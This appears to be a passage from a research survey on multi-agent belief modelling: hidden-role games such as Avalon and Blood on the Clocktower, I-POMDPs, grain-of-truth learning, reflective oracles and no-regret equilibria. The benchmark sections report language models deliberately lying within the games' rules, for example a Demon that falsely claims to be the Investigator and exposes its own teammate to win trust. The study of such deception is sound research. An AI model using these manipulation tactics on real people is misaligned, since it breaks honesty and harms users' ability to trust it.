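1. A small neural network, trained on over 100,000 online games, estimates how likely each player is to be a spy from the proposals, votes and mission results.
2. The language model reads the chat and the current belief about each player, and judges whether suspicion should go up, go down or stay the same. The program sets the prior for that player to $0.5 + \beta$, $0.5 - \beta$ or 0.5.
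3. A factor graph, which represents how the unknown roles constrain each other, combines these numbers with the rule that there are exactly two spies.
4. GRAIL supports a mission only if every member is more likely to be loyal than a spy. The language model writes its messages on the basis of the same beliefs.

The fixed voting rule in step 4 ensures that GRAIL acts on its belief, which language models often fail to do by themselves.

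The parameter $\beta$ starts near 0 and grows during the game. If it were 0.1, a judgement of "higher" would multiply the odds that a player is a spy by only 1.5, so even a very revealing remark could not outweigh strong evidence from the missions. The language model also receives the current belief as input for this judgement, so it may count some evidence twice.

Another reason GRAIL's beliefs are not exact posteriors is that its algorithm scores a player by the single most likely assignment in which that player is a spy, rather than adding up all such assignments. After the first failed mission in the five-player example, this method would give players 1 and 3 the same score, because each belongs to some pair with a weight of 0.7. Their correct probabilities of being spies are 55% and 30%. Exact ties should be rare with GRAIL's learned estimates, but the scores can still be misleading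 as probabilities.

In simulations, teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of their games, compared with 71% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, 43% for a prompting method called ReCon and 40% for o4-mini. Each team played only 80 games, so the lead over DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance. GRAIL had a clearer advantage in efficiency, generating less than a tenth as much text as any of the others. In mixed teams with ReCon, raising the number of GRAIL agents from none to four increased the average win rate from 20% to 68%. GRAIL also won 67% of its games in a controlled study with people new to Avalon.

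### How likely is a lie?

Updating on a statement with Bayes' rule requires the probability that a loyal player would have said it and the probability that a spy would have. For a mission vote, these probabilities come from the players' strategies. They are harder to estimate for a sentence, which may never have occurred before and whose meaning depends on the conversation so far. Speakers also choose their words with the listeners' inferences in mind. If a spy talks exactly as a loyal player would, the two probabilities are equal and the statement gives no information about the spy's role.

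Grouping sentences into a limited number of tactics is one way to get usable frequencies. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels statements from five-player Avalon with 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, half-truths and reverse accusations. Nine defensive tactics are open to both teams, so recognising one helps a listener infer the speaker's team only if one team uses it more. Other labels depend on what the listener is trying to infer. For example, a false claim is labelled an "honest mistake" or a "bold falsehood" depending on what the speaker knew.

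Saad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this collection to detect spies. On new games of the same kind, their best version matched Claude Opus 5.5 and outperformed three other frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. All the trained versions also improved on the untrained model in 20 games between people. The human games are the more important test because language models wrote most of the training dialogue, using roles, votes, results and tactics that a program had already set. Skilled spies in that dialogue used only tactics reserved for spies, whereas a real spy would avoid any tactic that gave them away.

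Mittal (2026) notes in *Triadic Werewolf* that in a game with two sides, every clue points to a single hidden side, so a model can do well from its knowledge of language without considering what its opponents want. Mittal adds a third role, the Jester. In common versions of Werewolf, a Jester wins by being voted out, so a player who acts suspiciously may be doing so on purpose.

Current models can deliberately exploit other players' inferences. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a village votes each day on whom to execute while a hidden Demon kills someone each night. Players on both teams have special powers. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. Its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil, and accused one of its own teammates, who had suggested the sacrifice in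 private. After the village executed the teammate, a good player used a real power to confirm that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

The village misjudged the likelihoods. Suppose it initially gives the self-declared Investigator a 50% chance of being honest, and an honest Investigator would name a real evil player 90% of the time. If evil players exposed a teammate only 5% of the time, a confirmed accusation would raise the chance of honesty to 95%. If they did so 60% of the time, it would rise only to 60%. The accusation was true in either case, but how strongly it supported the Investigator's honesty depended on how often the evil team chose to expose its own members.

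In another game, a player on Claude Opus 5.5's evil team influenced in advance what the village would infer if the game continued after an execution. The village was about to execute the real Demon, and this player knew that she would secretly become the new Demon, so the game would not end. She supported the execution but proposed that if the game continued, the village should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint makes the good team lose at once. The Saint agreed to the proposal, expecting the first execution to end the game.

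Patel gave each team copies of a single model, so the resulting ranking does not measure how well the models work out whom to trust among unfamiliar partners. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked highest, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which corresponds to winning 92% of the games between them. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equally good at playing evil. OpenAI's lead came from playing good, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence.

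## Agents that model each other: nested beliefs and the grain of truth

The Demon's trick in Blood on the Clocktower worked because its player could predict what the village would infer. An agent facing such an opponent needs beliefs about the opponent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the agent. HBA and MeLIBA take the others' behaviour as given, and the public-belief methods compute everyone's strategy together. When neither approach is possible, each player has to learn about the others while they are learning about that player.

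### A state that contains the other agent's beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the POMDP to this situation. In their interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), the hidden state that agent $i$ reasons about is a pair $(s, m_j)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m_j$ is a model of the other agent, $j$.

A model of $j$ can be a simple program that predicts $j$'s actions without attributing beliefs or aims to $j$. It can also be a type, which consists of $j$'s belief and $j$'s "frame", meaning the payoffs, abilities and everything else that determines how $j$ acts on that belief. Since $j$'s belief may cover models of $i$, the beliefs are nested.

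When $i$ takes action $a_i$ and observes $o_i$, its belief changes to

$$b_i'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, m_j} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j)\, T(s' \mid s, a)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a)\, \mathbb{1}[m_j \to m_j'].$$

Here $a$ is the pair of actions, and the last factor is 1 if an agent with model $m_j$ would have model $m_j'$ after taking $a_j$ and observing $o_j$. To update its belief, agent $i$ predicts what $j$ did, works out how both actions changed the world, and weighs each possibility by its own observation. It then considers everything $j$ might have observed and how $j$ would have updated its belief in each case, a step that has no counterpart in an ordinary POMDP.

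Agents cannot see each other's models or change them directly. One agent can influence another's beliefs only by changing something the other can observe. Agent $i$ does not have to see agent $j$'s actions, because it can infer them from their effects.

### Two agents and a tiger

The standard example is the tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The payoff is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the two-agent version, both agents choose at the same time and receive their own payoffs. If either opens a door, the tiger then moves behind a random door. An agent that listens also hears a creak from the left door, a creak from the right door or no creak, with 90% accuracy.

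A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the tiger and treats the other agent as noise in the environment. In the simplest case, it assumes that nobody else opens doors. One growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. If it believes the tiger is on the left with probability $p$, opening the door on the right earns $110p - 100$ on average, which is better than the −1 from listening when $p$ exceeds 0.9. A level-0 agent that looks only one step ahead therefore opens a door after two growls from the same side.

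A level-1 agent also has beliefs about what a level-0 agent believes. Suppose agent $i$ knows $j$ is the short-sighted level-0 agent just described, and both start with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Both listen twice, and $i$ hears the tiger on the left each time. Agent $i$ can then work out what $j$ probably heard.

| What $j$ heard | $j$'s belief that the tiger is on the left | Probability, according to $i$ | What $j$ does next |
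|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.97 | 0.701 | Opens the right door |
| Once from each side | 0.50 | 0.255 | Listens |
| Right twice | 0.03 | 0.044 | Opens the left door |

There is a 74.5% chance that $j$ is about to open a door, after which everything $i$ has learned about the tiger will be out of date.

If there are two steps left and no discounting, this changes what $i$ should do. Opening the right door now and listening afterwards earns 6.68 − 1 = 5.68. A level-0 agent in $i$'s position would instead listen again and open the right door if it hears a third growl from the left. It values this plan at 6.62, but the plan actually earns −1.85 on average. For example, suppose the agent hears the third growl together with a creak from the right. The level-0 agent is now 99.5% sure that the tiger is on the left, but the correct probability is 85%, because $j$ has probably just opened the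 right door. Opening the right door then loses 6 on average. A level-1 agent would avoid this mistake, but it would still expect only −0.12 from listening again, so it opens the right door now.

### Why the hierarchy stops

Beliefs about beliefs could continue without end, but no program can compute the belief update exactly for an infinite hierarchy. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the hierarchy from the bottom. Level-0 agents solve ordinary POMDPs. A level-1 agent uses those solutions to predict how level-0 agents will act, which gives it an ordinary POMDP to solve, and so on up to a chosen level.

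The lower-level models are complete before the agent starts to plan, so its choice of policy does not alter them. Repeated Bellman steps therefore converge, as in an ordinary MDP. The equation of Vasal and colleagues lacks this guarantee.

The disadvantage is that an agent cannot represent an opponent that reasons at its own level or above. In matching pennies, for example, suppose a level-0 player always chooses heads. A level-1 player who wants to mismatch chooses tails. A level-2 player who wants to match foresees this, also chooses tails, and wins every round. The level-1 player has no model of such an opponent, so it may keep losing without finding out why. Adding levels does not solve the problem, since a level-3 player would beat the level-2 player in the same way. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, and neither can gain by thinking further ahead.

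Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi connect this limit to self-reference. A fully optimal agent would need a model of an opponent that contains a model of the agent itself, which leads to difficulties like those in Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

Even a few levels require a lot of computation. With at most $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed for beliefs with an interactive particle filter, which uses samples to represent the beliefs at every level of the hierarchy. The filter does not reduce the number of possible plans, which also grows quickly. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out that an alternative method limits the number of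 plans but has to store a belief whose size grows exponentially with the other agent's planning horizon. In the tiger game, an agent can make six different observations at each step, so after five steps there are 7,776 sequences that $j$ might have observed.

An I-POMDP describes the problem from one agent's point of view. *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types* (Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, 2016) puts several such agents into one game and defines equilibrium for them. Each player's type includes an explicit belief hierarchy of finite depth, which replaces Harsanyi's abstract types and common prior.

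### When mutual learning leads to equilibrium

Players can also learn about each other without reasoning about each other's reasoning. Each can hold a prior over the others' strategies, update it by Bayes' rule and play a best response to the updated beliefs. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which play then approaches a Nash equilibrium. The players repeat the same game forever, see all past actions, know their own payoffs and discount future ones. They do not need to know each other's payoffs or share a prior.

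The condition concerns two probability distributions over infinite sequences of play. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution, which the players' actual strategies produce, and let $\mu_i$ be the distribution that player $i$ expects. The true distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to each player's expectations:

$$\mu(E) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu_i(E) > 0 \quad \text{for every event } E.$$

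This condition is stronger than requiring the player to give every finite sequence of actions a positive probability. Suppose an opponent chooses heads with probability 50% in each round, independently of earlier rounds, but the player is certain that the probability is 60%. Both distributions give every finite sequence a positive probability. But the event "heads comes up half the time in the long run" has probability 1 under the true distribution and 0 under the player's, so the condition fails. The condition holds if the player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a simpler requirement called the grain of truth.

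By the theorem, from some point on, every player's predictions of all future play are as close to the truth as one likes, and the players behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A short calculation shows why a grain of truth makes predictions accurate. If the prior gives the true strategies a weight of $w$, then $\mu_i$ gives every sequence at least $w$ times its true probability. It follows that

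$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\text{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\mu_i(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $h_t$ is the history before round $t$ and the distributions are over the actions in that round. Even with a weight of one in a thousand, the expected errors add up to at most 6.9 over the whole infinite game, so they must shrink towards zero.

Players who predict accurately and respond optimally are close to equilibrium, but a player may still be wrong about how the others would react to actions it never takes. The theorem therefore guarantees that observed play will resemble an equilibrium, but not that the players' full strategies will form one.

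The convergence guarantee also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Depending on their priors, the players either cooperate forever or eventually defect forever. If they also consider tit for tat possible, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider, so the guarantee no longer holds.

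The infinite horizon also matters, because the same condition does not imply approximate equilibrium play in long but finite games, as Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*. Sandroni (2000) later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for infinitely repeated games. According to Albrecht and colleagues, researchers have also extended Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result to I-POMDPs.

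### Why predicting well and optimising can conflict

Kalai and Lehrer's condition relates players' beliefs to the strategies they use, which are themselves best responses to those beliefs. Widening a player's beliefs to cover more opponents also changes the player's best response, which the opponents may then not consider possible. The question is whether any reasonably broad set of strategies contains the best responses to beliefs over that same set.

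John Nachbar argued in papers of 1997 and 2005 that the answer is often no. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result as a conflict between four properties of a set of strategies:

- Players learn to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set.
- The set remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of actions.
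- For every randomised strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability $\delta$.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies shows the conflict. Let $\sigma$ be a nearly best response for player 1, who wants to match. The set also contains a deterministic strategy $\sigma'$ that only takes actions with a probability above $\delta$ under $\sigma$. Swapping heads and tails in $\sigma'$ gives a strategy for player 2 that always chooses the opposite of $\sigma'$. Player 1 must be able to learn to predict this opponent, and once it can, a best response wins every round. But in each round $\sigma$ takes the same action as $\sigma'$, and so loses, with probability above $\delta$. If winning earns 1 and losing costs 1, $\sigma$ earns on average over $2\delta$ less per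 round than a best response, so it is not a nearly best response.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a different argument. They perturb the payoffs of a game like matching pennies by small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous distribution. A player who maximises its expected payoff randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose player 1 cares only about the current round and gets 1.1 instead of 1 for matching on heads. It is then indifferent only if it believes that player 2 will choose heads with a probability of exactly 20/41. A given prior can produce only countably many forecasts, one for each finite history, and the perturbation is drawn from a continuous range, so the probability that any forecast equals the required value is zero.

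The players therefore do not randomise. If they also learn to predict each other, whoever is about to lose a round will predict the loss and switch actions, so at least one player must be predicting badly or failing to optimise. The argument depends on drawing the payoffs only once. If the players drew new private payoffs in every round, a player's choice could look random to its opponent even though the player never randomised.

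Both results are consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which applies only when the condition holds. They show how hard it is to find broad beliefs that satisfy the condition.

### Mistakes that play never reveals

Bayesian games add another difficulty, because players have to learn how chance draws the types as well as how each type acts. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied this problem in 2004 and found, according to a summary by Albrecht and colleagues, that without a common prior, learning may stop at a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, which agree with everything the player observes but may be wrong about things it does not observe.

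The entry game, with its original payoffs, has such an equilibrium. Suppose that 20% of entrants are strong, but the incumbent thinks that 60% are. It meets a new entrant in each round and sees only whether the firm enters and its own earnings. The incumbent accommodates every entrant because it earns 1 from accommodating either type and expects an average of only 0.2 from fighting. Both types correctly expect to be accommodated, so they enter. Because the incumbent earns the same amount from both, it cannot learn the mixture from its earnings. Fighting would actually earn 1.4 on average, but the incumbent never tries it. Everyone's observations match their beliefs, but the incumbent's strategy is not a best response to the true mixture.

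Kalai and Lehrer's players can also hold untested mistaken beliefs, but these are about how other players would react. Different strategies for those players could produce the same play and make the beliefs true, which is why the play still looks like a Nash equilibrium. The incumbent is wrong about the lottery that draws the types, and no change in anyone's strategy would make its belief true. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Yaw Nyarko that players in repeated games may settle on play that is not a Nash equilibrium if they have different priors and meet only a weaker condition than absolute continuity.

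If the players find out the types after each round, they can correct such mistakes. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, Tao and Xu (2026) analyse players who repeat a Bayesian game without knowing the distribution of types. The players know only its parametric family, and they start with different priors over its parameters. In each round they play an equilibrium given their current beliefs, then see everyone's true types. Tao and Xu prove that play converges to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium for the true distribution, and bound its distance from that equilibrium after any given number of rounds.

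In the entry game, suppose the incumbent believes there is a 60% chance that an entrant is strong, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it had seen 6 strong entrants out of 10. If it then sees the types of 20 more and 4 are strong, its estimate falls to 10/30, which is exactly the threshold below which fighting becomes the better choice.

Tao and Xu's guarantee assumes that players care only about the current round and that their actions don't affect which types they observe, so nobody has a reason to hide or reveal anything. It also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's prior and attitude to risk, which prevents a hierarchy of beliefs from forming. Finally, the theorems require continuous actions, such as prices, and conditions that make the equilibrium unique. One such condition is that a player's own action affects its incentives more than all its rivals' actions combined.

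### A prior that contains the agents themselves

In 2016, Leike and colleagues found a broad set of strategies that contains best responses to its own members. It includes every strategy that a computer program can carry out. Their construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may flip coins and consult the oracle itself. Each question is whether a program $T$, given an input $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

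This freedom to randomise prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering no fails for the same reason. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed. The oracle also handles programs that sometimes run forever, by assigning their missing probability to one output or the other in a consistent way.

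The set consists of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. A Bayesian agent with a prior over this set belongs to the set itself, for two reasons:

1. A program with the oracle can compute the agent's predictions, which average over all the strategies in the set.
2. A program with the oracle can also choose the agent's best action. If actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have long-term values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1, one can write a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1)/2$. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes $\alpha$ if the answer is yes and $\beta$ if it is no.

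In matching pennies, the two values can be exactly equal, and the agent's choice then depends on the oracle's random answer. Agents that only maximise their payoffs can therefore randomise as equilibrium requires. Wyeth and colleagues extend the 2016 work and prove that Bayesian players with suitable priors over this set satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition in any computable repeated game they know.

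The construction avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the third property on his list. A strategy can query the oracle in round $t$ about the $t$-th program in a list of all programs, then do the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set appears somewhere on the list, and in the corresponding round it takes an action to which the opposing strategy gives probability zero. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because the set is countable and so payoffs cannot be perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the agents' predictions enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

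No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the right answers, although we can't tell how close they are at any point. The program assigns approximate answers to the first $k$ questions, then runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps to look for contradictions. If it finds any, it goes back and tries other answers. It then repeats the process with more questions, more steps and greater precision.

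All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify in the real world, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

If players do not know which game they are playing, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they learn to respond optimally to each other. Leike and colleagues again use matching pennies, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Player 1, who wants to match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads. Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each may have a prior that gives a high probability to a world in which changing its behaviour leads to a reward of 0 forever. Neither player then tries anything else, so neither learns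 that this would not happen.

Thompson sampling solves this problem by making agents explore. Each agent samples a possible environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then samples again. If all players do this with suitable priors, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1 in any computable game, even if they start out unaware that other players exist. They may still respond badly in situations that never arise, because they never learn about those situations.

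### Agents that predict their own actions

In all these models, an agent's beliefs cover everything except its own choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this exception. Its "embedded" agents hold beliefs over whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent can then treat its own action as evidence about what another agent will do, for instance if the two run the same program or have had similar training.

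Suppose that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. An agent believes that, whichever choice it makes, its opponent will make the same one with probability $p$. Its expected payoff is $3p$ given that it cooperates and $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$ given that it defects, so cooperating looks better if $p$ is above 5/7. An agent facing an exact copy of itself has $p = 1$, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

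This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to receive. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not affect what the copy does. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the copy defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. An evidential reasoner can reply that when two copies are certain to choose alike, the outcomes worth 5 and 0 never happen. Nash equilibrium matches the causal view because it requires that no player can gain by changing their own action while the others' strategies stay fixed. The only equilibrium here is therefore for both to defect.

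Meulemans and colleagues therefore define new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents act optimally given the true similarities between them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. They supply the grain of truth by using reflective oracles and a prior over all computable universes that favours simple ones. A universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so this prior makes the agents expect some similarity from the start.

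The word "subjective" matters because an agent that always cooperates never observes what its opponent would do if the agent defected, so experience may not correct its estimate of that case. The correlation it expects is justified if the opponent is an exact copy, but two agents that merely behave alike may keep cooperating because each expects a correlation that doesn't exist.

### Learning without beliefs

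An agent that uses a no-regret algorithm doesn't need a prior, a model of the other players or an oracle. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all past rounds and what the player earned. An algorithm is no-regret if the average regret per round approaches zero, whatever the other players do. Regret matching, which TISP-CFR and the poker programs use, is one example.

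When every player in an ordinary game uses such an algorithm, their average play over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) recall in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Similar guarantees hold for games with chance moves and hidden information, including Bayesian games. A player can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each type it might have, much as Selten treats types as separate players.

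The result is a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over types and actions in which no type can gain by switching to a single fixed action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a, \theta) \mid \theta_i\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}, \theta) \mid \theta_i\big] \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ type } \theta_i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

The expectations are over the joint distribution. Nobody has to know the prior, because chance draws the types in every round and the payoffs reflect their frequencies.

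A no-regret incumbent would escape the self-confirming equilibrium of the entry game. With 20% strong entrants and everyone entering, always accommodating adds 0.4 of regret per round, or 400 after 1,000 rounds, so the algorithm has to start fighting. It needs to find out what fighting would have earned, either by learning the entrant's type after each round or by deliberately fighting occasionally to see what happens, which the Bayesian incumbent did not do.

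The equilibrium is weaker than Nash because the players' actions may be correlated through their shared history. If two drivers in the earlier game of Chicken take turns to swerve, each averages 4 points. Against the other driver's same sequence of moves, always swerving would earn 0.5 and always driving straight would earn 3.5, so neither driver has regret. Two drivers who chose independently with the same frequencies would swerve together a quarter of the time and crash a quarter of the time. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each swerves one time in eight and averages 0.125 points. Correlation helps the drivers here, but the guarantee does not determine which coarse correlated equilibrium the players will approach, and some are bad for everyone.

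An outsider can influence that outcome. Yorulmaz and Başar study a mediator who wants no-regret players to reach its preferred equilibrium but doesn't know their payoffs. The mediator recommends actions, makes payments that depend on the outcome, and sees only how each game turns out. Their algorithm learns the players' incentives from these outcomes and steers play towards that equilibrium, while the average payment per round falls towards zero. The players have to learn separately in each context the mediator presents, but they don't need to know what the mediator wants.
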